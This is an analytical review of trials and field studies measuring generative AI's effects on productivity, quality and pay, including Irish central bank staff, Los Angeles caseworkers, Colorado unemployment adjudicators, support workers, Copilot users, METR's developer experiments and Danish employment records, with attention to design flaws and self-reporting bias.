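Most studies of AI and reorganization do not measure output. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses mentions of generative AI in job advertisements to track its adoption by firms. It argues that firms which had adopted remote work found AI easier to take up because they had already paid for the data systems, cloud access and security that both technologies need. On calls with investors, firms mention these investments in connection with both remote work and AI. This fits the theory, and suggests that agencies with old systems will find AI harder to adopt. But job advertisements show what firms are hiring for, and provide little evidence of whether their work has improved.

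*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that average gains have been modest in early workplace data. It cites work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which the effects varied considerably with employers' encouragement and complementary investment. Employers that encourage AI may also be better employers in other ways, so the variation doesn't establish that encouragement or investment caused the differences.

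Gains may also depend on skill in using the tool. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that simulated early-career work, in which people have to learn, summarize and apply technical information. It argues that gains depend on tacit skills in working with the AI, which organizations rarely teach. If so, a pilot that gives staff a licence but no training will understate what trained staff could do, though an experiment on simulated tasks can't show whether a real office's training would produce those skills.

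*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) studies people's use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for carrying out software tasks with little supervision, and repeats the comparison with electricity: early effects may understate the eventual gains because firms haven't yet redesigned their work. It also notes that factory owners had to rebuild their plants, whereas an office can try out a new way of working with AI quite cheaply, so the gains may arrive sooner. A shorter expected delay makes the theory easier to test, because it leaves less time to excuse a lack of results. The expectation of faster gains applies less well to an agency whose main obstacles are statutes and pay grades, which cheap software doesn't change.

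### What would count against the theory

If the theory is stated loosely, it can excuse any disappointing result. When a pilot finds no gain, a supporter can say the office hadn't reorganized enough, and if reorganizing doesn't help either, that it was done the wrong way or needs more time. The rival explanation is that the tool does little for the task. Where staff already write renewal letters from a template in five minutes, or have to check every sentence of a draft against the file, reorganizing the work may not help much.

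Testing all four combinations in the table would help distinguish the two explanations. Offices with both changes should produce about 115 if the changes are complements, but about 105 (the old output plus 2 plus 3) if the tool is only a small help. A result near 105 would be strong evidence against the theory for that tool and that reorganization. So would finding that offices where caseworkers could already decide and the data was already good gained no more from the tool than other offices did. If the gain had not grown by a date fixed in advance, that would be weaker evidence against the theory.

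The theory is most vulnerable on timing. American factories had decades to reorganize around computers, yet Acemoglu and colleagues found that the advantage of computer-intensive industries outside computer-making had disappeared by 2009. Defenders can point to the British takeovers, where gains appeared within two or three years. Both findings could be right, because the British result held in retail, wholesale and similar industries while the American data covered only manufacturing, but neither covers work like that of a benefits office.

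*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the empirical literature on complementarity, recommends studying whole systems of changes instead of a few selected ones. That is sensible for a theory about systems, but five optional changes give 32 combinations, and few agencies have enough comparable offices to try them all. An agency would learn more by naming, before the pilot starts, the one change it expects to matter most. In the licensing office, that would be letting caseworkers decide simple renewals, because the drafts were waiting for the official's signature.

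## Controlled trials with public officials

In a controlled trial, researchers choose at random which officials get a tool, just as subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh were chosen at random to get smartcards first. Differences in skill, enthusiasm and workload then tend to even out between the groups, including differences that nobody recorded.

Differences between the groups never even out perfectly, especially among a few dozen people. Researchers therefore report a p-value, the probability that a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. A p-value of 0.8 means that luck alone would produce such a difference four times out of five. Most researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In good trials, graders also mark the work without knowing who used AI, and researchers publish their main measure in advance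 so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

Researchers have run many controlled trials of AI tools on writing tasks, but few have involved public officials. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that generative AI usually speeds up this work but doesn't always improve it, and that the trial settings are often unrealistic.

### Opposite results on two tasks

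The Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, set up a trial of generative AI in 2024. Carey (2024), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, registered the plan that April, with answer quality as the main measure and time as a secondary one. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in a paper of the same title, report the results for 143 staff, about 7% of the bank's workforce.

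Some participants answered questions about an insurer's published report on its solvency and finances, and others analysed a large insurance dataset. Everyone first took a short test without AI. Some were then randomly assigned to use a web application built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The rest worked from a PDF of the report or an Excel file with ready-made summary tables. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

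| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality, from 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Documents: time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes | −34% |
| Data: quality, out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |
| Data: time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes | +3% (not significant) |

If the bank had tested only the documents task, it could have reported that the tool made its staff more accurate and a third faster.

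Part of the gain on documents probably comes from how the bank marked the answers, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out. Two of the questions, such as whether the firm had clearly documented its organizational structure, invited a plain yes or no. About a third of the unaided staff gave only a yes or no to one of them, and a quarter did so on the other, which scored 0 or 1 out of 4. Fewer than 5% of the AI group did this, because the application tended to write a fuller answer even when the question didn't call for one. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and scores on the first test reduced the estimate from 0.32 points to 0.23, a gain of about 12%, though two more flexible statistical methods put it at 0.30 and 0.34.

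The tool did best on questions whose answers were in one part of the document. It did worse when a good answer had to draw on material from throughout the document, which is closer to what a caseworker does with a thick file.

The time saving is less certain than the quality gain because participants worked when it suited them and recorded their own times, under a 60-minute limit that the bank couldn't enforce. If using an impressive tool makes people remember a task as shorter, the AI group's times will be biased downward, and random assignment doesn't prevent that. However, many participants told the researchers that they had spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers, so they might have been faster with practice.

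The data result has a different weakness. The bank let staff choose their task to keep them from dropping out, and those with data skills chose the data task. Of the 67 people who took it, 49 had scored full marks on the first test. The control group then scored 91% with a spreadsheet that already contained the summary tables. GPT-4o could do little to raise scores that high, but could lower them a lot by misleading people. The trial therefore doesn't show how the tool would affect someone who has never used a summary table. Members of the AI group with more experience of generative AI scored higher, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the shortfall.

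About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and the AI applications failed for up to three hours at a time during the trial week. People whose application kept failing had more reason to give up than people using a PDF. If more of them did give up, the remaining AI group overrepresents people for whom the tool worked.

### Correct and incorrect suggestions

In the United States, Nava, a company that builds software for public services, has developed a chatbot for caseworkers at nonprofits. The caseworkers help people find out what they qualify for and apply for it, but don't decide claims. Because they cover a dozen or more programmes, they often meet questions outside their expertise.

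*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help caseworkers. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a federal benefit for buying groceries. The clients in the questions were invented, but the questions covered mistakes that government auditors often find in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one.

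The researchers generated the suggestions beforehand with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, rather than using a live chatbot, and had food stamp experts check them. They then set the accuracy of each caseworker's suggestions, from 53% to 100%. This design makes the findings less dependent on a particular model, because a caseworker reading a correct suggestion is in much the same position whether it came from GPT-4o or its successor.

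| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Their accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% | |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

Across all 94, accuracy was 70.4%, a gain of 21.4 percentage points. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the company's own summary, give the improvement as "an average of 40%". This must be a relative increase, since 21.4 is about 44% of 49. It can't mean that caseworkers' accuracy rose 40 percentage points, from 49% to 89%, because even nearly perfect suggestions raised it by only 27 points. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a catalogue entry for Nava's full report, repeats the 40% without clarifying it.

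The 21.4-point gain is an average across a mix of accuracy levels that the researchers chose. They gave more than half of the participants in the AI group suggestions that were at least 96% correct. Nava's actual chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a subset when it had to answer in its own words. For a chatbot of that quality, the gain is probably between those in the second and third rows of the table.

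On easy questions, about 75% of caseworkers without suggestions were right, compared with about 30% of those who saw an incorrect one. Caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, and the correlation between how accurate they thought their suggestions were and how accurate they really were was only 0.04. As a result, they also often rejected good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". An agency that buys a better model should therefore expect its caseworkers to be less accurate than the model's test scores imply.

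The control group's 49% measures what caseworkers know by heart, because the researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other outside help. At work they can open the policy manual or ask a colleague. The gain over a caseworker with a manual and a few minutes is likely to be smaller than 21 points, although looking things up would take longer. The trial found no saving in time. Caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without, even though they didn't have to type anything to get the suggestions.

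### Three ways to judge one tool in Colorado

The Irish bank asked people to do tasks resembling their work, and Gosciak and colleagues wrote questions resembling clients' questions. Stanford University researchers came closer to the actual job in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. State adjudicators worked on real unemployment insurance claims that their agency had already decided.

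An adjudicator has to establish why a job ended, because someone who lost a job through no fault of their own can qualify for unemployment benefits, while someone who quit without good reason generally can't. When the claimant and the employer disagree, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both and waits for the replies, which can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep a private spreadsheet of stock questions that they adapt to each case. The researchers watched them at work and picked this step because it was slow, tedious and hard for new staff to learn.

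Their tool uses two language models. One reads the claim and proposes topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics and can add instructions. The other model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Both are versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers further trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on questions by the agency's most experienced adjudicators. They used small open models because claimants' records could not leave the agency's secure computers, a constraint that many agencies share.

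Eight adjudicators each worked through ten old claims a week. They were randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, then alternated weekly. This crossover design compares each adjudicator with themselves, so it matters less that some write much better questions than others. The claims were a sample of 200 in which the employee had quit, and none of the eight had handled them before. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts instead of the expected 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

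The software timed the drafting. To judge quality, six of the agency's quality reviewers and senior managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send to a real person. They made 1,598 of these comparisons without knowing where any draft came from. The drafts came from the weeks with and without the tool, from the model with no human editing, and from the questions the agency had actually sent when it handled the claim.

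| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjudicators' ratings | All eight rated the tool very or somewhat useful |
| Unedited model drafts against the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the model's 54% of the time and the originals 31% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it: quality | No significant difference (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it: time | 4 seconds shorter on average (p = 0.8) |

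Only the control group showed that the same adjudicators did about as well, in about the same time, without the tool. Six of the eight said they would use it regularly, and the other two said they would use it sometimes, so an agency that looked only at these ratings would have had good reason to buy it. Comparing the model's drafts with the agency's own past work would have made the agency more confident, although 90 comparisons with a p-value of 0.1 are weak evidence.

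The adjudicators gave honest ratings, but only half thought the tool saved time, one calling it "a great timesaver". They may have valued it for other reasons, such as a less tedious start to each draft. Their satisfaction has some value to an agency that struggles to keep its staff, but it doesn't measure how much time the tool saved.

The timing data suggest that editing used up the time the tool saved. With the tool, adjudicators finished somewhat more of their drafts in under two minutes (p = 0.1), but these were claims that needed little work anyway. On complicated claims, the model produced a draft quickly, and adjudicators spent the time saved editing it to focus on what mattered. They sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the unedited ones, so the editing was worth doing.

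Adjudicators also asked more questions with the tool, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8. The extra questions might have spared everyone another round of letters, or they might only have given claimants and employers more to answer. The trial didn't test this because nobody sent the questionnaires.

With only eight adjudicators, the trial could easily have missed a modest gain in quality, but its failure to find any improvement is strong evidence against a large one.

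### Why the adjudicators did so well without help

Reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26% (p = 0.001). This margin was at least as large as the one for the model's drafts. If the agency had introduced the tool without a trial and compared the results with earlier years, it would have credited the tool with an improvement that had another cause.

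Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The adjudicators may have been better than average, since the agency selected them based on their interest, their availability and their managers' choice. The conditions may have been unusually good, because nobody had a backlog and the trial software showed the claimant's and the employer's accounts on one screen. Or the adjudicators may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

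The tendency to take more care when observed is called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. In the popular account, workers there produced more whether researchers turned the lights up or down, because someone was paying attention to them. The economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the surviving lighting data in 2011 and found no such pattern, only subtler signs of an effect, but the idea is still useful as a warning.

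The Colorado adjudicators knew throughout the trial that someone would review their drafts, so the Hawthorne effect should have improved their work on both sides of the main comparison. This doesn't bias the comparison much, but it can hide a real benefit. If the tool mainly helps by catching points that tired adjudicators overlook, it will add little when they are being careful enough to catch those points themselves.

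The three explanations lead to different predictions about everyday use. If the participants were unusually expert, the tool should help the agency's newer staff. If they did well because they had time, it should help when claims surge. If they did well because they were being observed, it should help once the observation ends, though by then adjudicators may also be checking its drafts less carefully. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model would likely improve quality in practice, especially when an agency has hired many inexperienced people in a crisis. This conclusion is plausible but untested, and it relies on the comparison with only 90 pairs.

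It is also possible that the adjudicators asked better questions because they saw both accounts on one screen. If so, the agency could get much of the improvement more cheaply by redesigning its case software, without a language model. Only a trial that varied the screen and the model separately could settle this.

### Whether weaker staff gain most

Some people can benefit from a tool even when its average effect is zero. Two of the Colorado adjudicators said the tool often helped them notice topics they would have missed, while five said it did so rarely or sometimes. Those two asked 1.1 more questions per draft with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their aided drafts to unaided ones (p < 0.001). Reviewers rated the pair's unaided work well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when the two used the tool.

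For a benefits agency, this could matter more than saving a few minutes, since claimants with the same facts should get the same treatment whoever handles the file. But the evidence is thin. That p-value comes from 96 comparisons but only two people, whom the researchers identified from a survey taken after the two had used the tool. People whose drafts had improved would naturally report that it helped. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced adjudicators, but they grouped people by their survey answers, not by years of service or a prior test.

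The Irish trial tested staff beforehand. Among those who scored in the lower half on that test and then used AI, the average score on the documents task rose from 1.38 to 2.12. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because people who land in the bottom half on one test have often had a bad day and do better on the next. The comparison is cleaner in the upper half, where scores fell on the second, slightly harder task from 2.72 to 2.05 without AI and from 2.67 to 2.28 with it. The tool therefore raised strong staff's scores by about 0.3 points, close to the average gain for all staff. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the largest gains in the lower half, which may well be right, but the difference between the halves is smaller than it appears from the before-and-after scores.

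*AI and jobs* describes an experiment with law students that found a similar pattern for GPT-4. Quality improved only modestly overall and mostly among the weaker students, while both strong and weak students worked faster. Nava's summary also reports that newer staff benefit most, but Gosciak and colleagues found only a weak link between caseworkers' years of experience and their accuracy, which gives that claim little support. These trials make it fairly likely that AI narrows gaps in quality on some tasks. They provide much less evidence about which staff are weaker, and an agency that wanted to give licences to the people who would gain most couldn't choose them by length of service.

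### Judges and policy advisers

The officials in these trials read, advise or gather facts. Judges have the authority to decide, and a tool could change their work in ways that measuring time would miss. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) put GPT-4o in the judge's place rather than giving judges a tool. They gave the model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent.

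GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done in the same experiment, while sympathy swayed the professional judges. This doesn't show what a judge using GPT-4o would decide, or how quickly, but it does show why quality is hard to score in this setting. Posner and Saran treat sympathy as legally irrelevant, so by their standard a tool that steered judges towards precedent would improve their decisions. Someone who thinks judges should have room for mercy would say the tool made those decisions worse.

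Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a trial in Australia to test generative AI on policy advice, which is hard to mark. They planned for 10 to 20 public servants to complete four fictional tasks each, two with generative AI and two without, with up to 30 minutes per task. Senior public servants from outside the study would mark the answers. Leigh and Wong didn't name the model in the registration. They scheduled the tasks for August and September 2024 and don't appear to have published any results.

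A missing result matters even when the trial was small, because researchers and agencies have less reason to write up a trial that found nothing or went wrong, so the published ones may give too favourable an impression. Registration at least leaves a public record that someone planned the test. The widely heard Australian figure of an hour saved per day comes from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot among 7,600 staff, who estimated the saving themselves. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) describes the trial as non-randomized.

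### What test cases leave out

In the trial with Los Angeles caseworkers, a suggestion appeared beside every question. At work, a caseworker has to remember the chatbot exists, decide it is worth opening and type a question. Chen and colleagues also tested Nava's live chatbot under those conditions, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined during the pilot.

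Nava Labs, the division that built the chatbot, describes what discouraged caseworkers from using it. Some check benefits only once or twice a month and forgot about the tool. Others felt they already knew the answer, or found it quicker to give the client a phone number. The chatbot couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines. Some worried that its rules were out of date, and some preferred to check official websites.

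The trial's 21-point gain applies only to questions that caseworkers put to the chatbot. If, hypothetically, a caseworker faced 20 difficult questions a week and asked the chatbot about one, the same gain on that question would raise accuracy across all 20 by about one point. A strong effect in a trial can therefore be hard to see in an office. In the pilot, use varied by site and was higher where managers kept encouraging it and staff took part in the training, so one prompt a week isn't necessarily the most that staff would use it.

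The pilot had a non-random comparison group and tried to measure whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs less taxing. The results were inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. User opinion was more mixed than in Colorado. Forty per cent of respondents would recommend the chatbot to colleagues, and the net score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) was 11, which implies that about 29% were critics.

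Other omissions could make the trials understate the benefits. The Irish staff had the tool for a week, and the Colorado adjudicators used it on about 50 claims each, in alternate weeks. People who check every line in their first weeks may check less once they know where a model tends to make mistakes. None of the trials reorganized the work, so their results leave out any gains that depend on doing so.

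The three completed trials also used tools built on 2024 models, and newer models are far stronger. The Irish data result is probably the most dated, since current models handle calculation and spreadsheets much better than GPT-4o did. The Colorado result may last longer because, although a better draft needs less editing, an adjudicator who is legally responsible for the claim still has to read both sides' accounts to check whether the draft missed anything.

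Claimants in the Colorado trial also couldn't reply to the adjudicators' questions, because the claims were historical. The researchers could measure the time an adjudicator spent writing questions, a small part of a process that may last weeks, but not whether better questions brought clearer replies, saved a second round of letters or led to a correct decision. They used reviewers' preferences as a proxy for those outcomes. Magesh and colleagues name the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals as the next things to measure, all of which require live claims.

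## Field experiments and employment records in ordinary offices

The officials in the controlled trials worked on test questions or on claims that their agency had already decided. In a field experiment, people do their ordinary jobs, with real customers and colleagues, while researchers compare those who have a tool with those who don't. Companies have run most of the field experiments on AI tools, so how much an agency can learn from these experiments depends on how closely the work studied resembles casework.

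### Answering customers

Customer support is the commercial work most similar to staffing a benefits helpline. A worker reads a complaint, looks up the account, works out which procedure applies and replies, often while handling other conversations.

In 2020 and 2021, a large American company that sells business software gave its support staff an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Staff got it at different times, so *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) could use records on 5,172 people to compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

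With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Less skilled staff resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. New staff using the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six. When a software failure cut off the suggestions, staff who had used them still did better than before the rollout, so they seem to have learned from the tool.

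The company decided who got the assistant first, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized rollout would give. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on pay. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the 15% increase in output is a poor forecast of what a support team would gain today. The study does show that even an early model could raise output in a job that consisted almost entirely of the task it helped with.

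The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomized test on work that is closer still to claims handling. Its support staff deal with refunds, returns and delivery charges under standard procedures, and Alibaba randomly gave some of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings from customers. However, customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. A benefits office with these results would have seen an improvement if it surveyed its callers, but not if it counted repeat calls.

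The fifth of Alibaba's staff whose ratings had been highest got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers contacted customer service again. Ni and colleagues found that these workers spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted a routine that already worked. Studies at two companies have now found a small loss of quality among the best staff. The larger gains for weaker staff also fit the results of an online experiment with 1,174 adults. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task.

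### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent carries out work itself instead of suggesting replies to a person, as an assistant does. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes Alibaba's test of an agent that handled some chats while workers supervised it and handled the remaining chats themselves. The test covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024.

Two features of this design limit what an agency could learn from it. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the test ended, so there was no comparison group for measuring whether supervisors became less attentive over the following months. Workers also earned money for each eligible chat whether or not the agent handled it, which gave them a reason to let it work. A salaried caseworker who signs the decision has less reason to let an agent handle a case and more reason to check its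 work.

Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered an experiment with about 2,000 employees of one large company. Some would use AI agents built with local knowledge, some a centrally developed agent, and some the standard version of Microsoft Copilot. The main measure is the quality of their work. Bojinov planned to run the experiment over ten days in February 2026 and has not posted results. The participants were to do set tasks, so it will resemble the Irish central bank's trial more than a study of ordinary work.

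### Email, meetings and documents

General office work has no obvious unit to count, like a resolved chat. Microsoft could partly get around this problem because its software logs what people do in it. Between September 2023 and October 2024, it ran an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. For six months, a random half of the workers had Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the company's email, meeting and document programs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used the logs to see what changed in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Most of these researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the tool, but they measured behaviour and reported several results that don't help sales.

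Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They still replied to about as many conversations, about as quickly.

Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Time in Word and the number of documents finished also stayed about the same. Regular users completed documents with several authors about 25% sooner (three days sooner on documents that took twelve), but they were no faster with documents they wrote alone.

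Dillon and colleagues think workers changed the habits they could change by themselves. Anyone can handle their own inbox differently, but shortening meetings takes everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence. This fits the theory that gains depend on reorganizing the work. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that AI notes may also make meetings more useful, leading people to move more work into them, such as brainstorming sessions, so that total meeting time stays the same.

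The logs don't record what people wrote, whether someone who read a summary instead of the whole conversation missed something, or how workers used the time they saved. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, defined as any block of at least half an hour without email during the working day. Much of that gain follows directly from the drop in email, and workers could have spent those hours on anything.

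Agency staff also spend much of the week on email, so the email result probably applies to them better than the support results do. An agency deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should start from the 1.3-hour estimate, because the 3.6-hour estimate applies only to people who use the tool regularly. The average worker with a licence used it in 41% of weeks. That average was 6% in one firm and 75% in another.

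### Belief against the clock

Few agencies have logs as good as Microsoft's, so most ask their staff how much time a tool saves. Staff then have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, compared such estimates with recorded times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, for which METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the list was fixed beforehand, nobody could appear more productive by splitting one task into three.

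| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Recorded time | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but it had increased it by about that much. The confidence interval for the recorded slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown would mean that AI had not saved them time.

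Participants logged their own time, though the researchers checked some of the logs against screen recordings. Participants also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. People can therefore judge reasonably well how long work takes and still be wrong about how long it would have taken with a different tool.

Becker and colleagues looked for reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on tasks they knew well. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make an hour feel shorter, but the evidence for this is unclear. Half of the Colorado adjudicators misjudged their drafting tool in the same way, though less severely. Coding differs from casework, but a caseworker who knows the rules by heart, unlike a new recruit, is in a similar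 position to these developers.

Counting output would also have been misleading, because the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they could use AI. Researchers still use such counts to study newer tools. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a report that staff at the AI company Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues at METR disagree. An eightfold rise is far too large to be explained by the padding seen in 2025, but the result still depends on an assumption about quality that can't be tested by counting code.

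The sample of sixteen developers is small, and the 19% figure depends partly on the method. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) re-analysed METR's data and always found a slowdown. It was 19% or 24% depending on how he averaged the tasks, and 34% when he did not correct for the AI group's slightly harder tasks. However, each developer did each task only once, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anything from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

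### What METR found with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to AI agents that edit code with little supervision. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

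METR thinks the real gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept back tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how much time a task had taken. An agency that tests a tool only after its staff depend on it is likely to have similar trouble finding a fair comparison group.

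Other methods give much larger numbers, but each relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. In another note that month, METR (2026) used an AI model to make that estimate for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The staff had chosen which tasks to give to AI, and presumably picked ones that suited it.

In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. This may be partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, and count a week saved, even though they would not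 have built it without AI. An official in a ministry might count time saved in the same way on a briefing note that nobody had requested.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious.

The slowdown is probably out of date, because the tools have improved so much. There is less reason to think that people have become better at estimating how long their work would have taken without the tools. The size of the error was measured in 16 people using one generation of tools, so it doesn't justify subtracting forty points from every self-reported saving. But a self-reported saving of 20% doesn't rule out a loss.

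### Pay and hours in Denmark

Researchers can also check what workers say against official records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected early by chatbots, including office clerks, accountants, legal professionals and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark sent out the survey, so the researchers could link each person's answers to official monthly records of their pay, hours and occupation.

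Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. For users without encouragement, the difference was about 4%. The records show that these gaps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a researcher with only a single survey might have wrongly credited AI with them. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay had changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences. If users' pay rose from 109 to 112 while other people's rose from 100 to 103, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

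The estimates were close to zero for both pay and recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Encouraging chatbot use did not change how many people workplaces hired. The same method showed that users were more likely to have changed occupation, so it can detect differences.

In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), workers reported average time savings of 3%. Even if they had received the whole 3% as higher pay, the effect would have been only slightly larger than the smallest effect the study could rule out. The result for people who said they saved more than an hour a day is more informative, because an hour is about an eighth of a working day. Their pay didn't change detectably either.

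The survey answers suggest where the saved time went. Among users, 85% said they had moved it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. About 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had not used a chatbot also reported new tasks, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. A benefits office could similarly get extra work if claimants began sending longer, AI-written letters.

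Pay is an indirect measure of productivity, especially in government. A clerk on a fixed pay scale who works 10% faster earns the same, and the recorded hours of salaried staff usually follow their contracts. The Danish data are therefore weak evidence of whether public offices got more done. They are better evidence that, by the end of 2024, employers who encouraged chatbots had not noticeably cut staff or raised pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company revenue figures after 2022, so they couldn't check output, and their records end before AI agents became common in offices.

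### Large effects on tasks and small effects on jobs

The studies measured different things, and their results look less contradictory when sorted by outcome. A dash means the study gives no main result for that outcome.

| Study | Time | Output | Quality | Pay and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US support staff (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Shorter chats | +15% issues per hour | Slightly worse among the best staff | – |
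| Alibaba support staff (Ni and colleagues) | Shorter chats | – | Better ratings, same rate of repeat contact | – |
| Copilot in 66 firms (Dillon and colleagues) | 1.3 hours a week less on email | No clear rise in documents | – | – |
| Software developers, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | 19% longer | Tasks fixed in advance | Similar | – |
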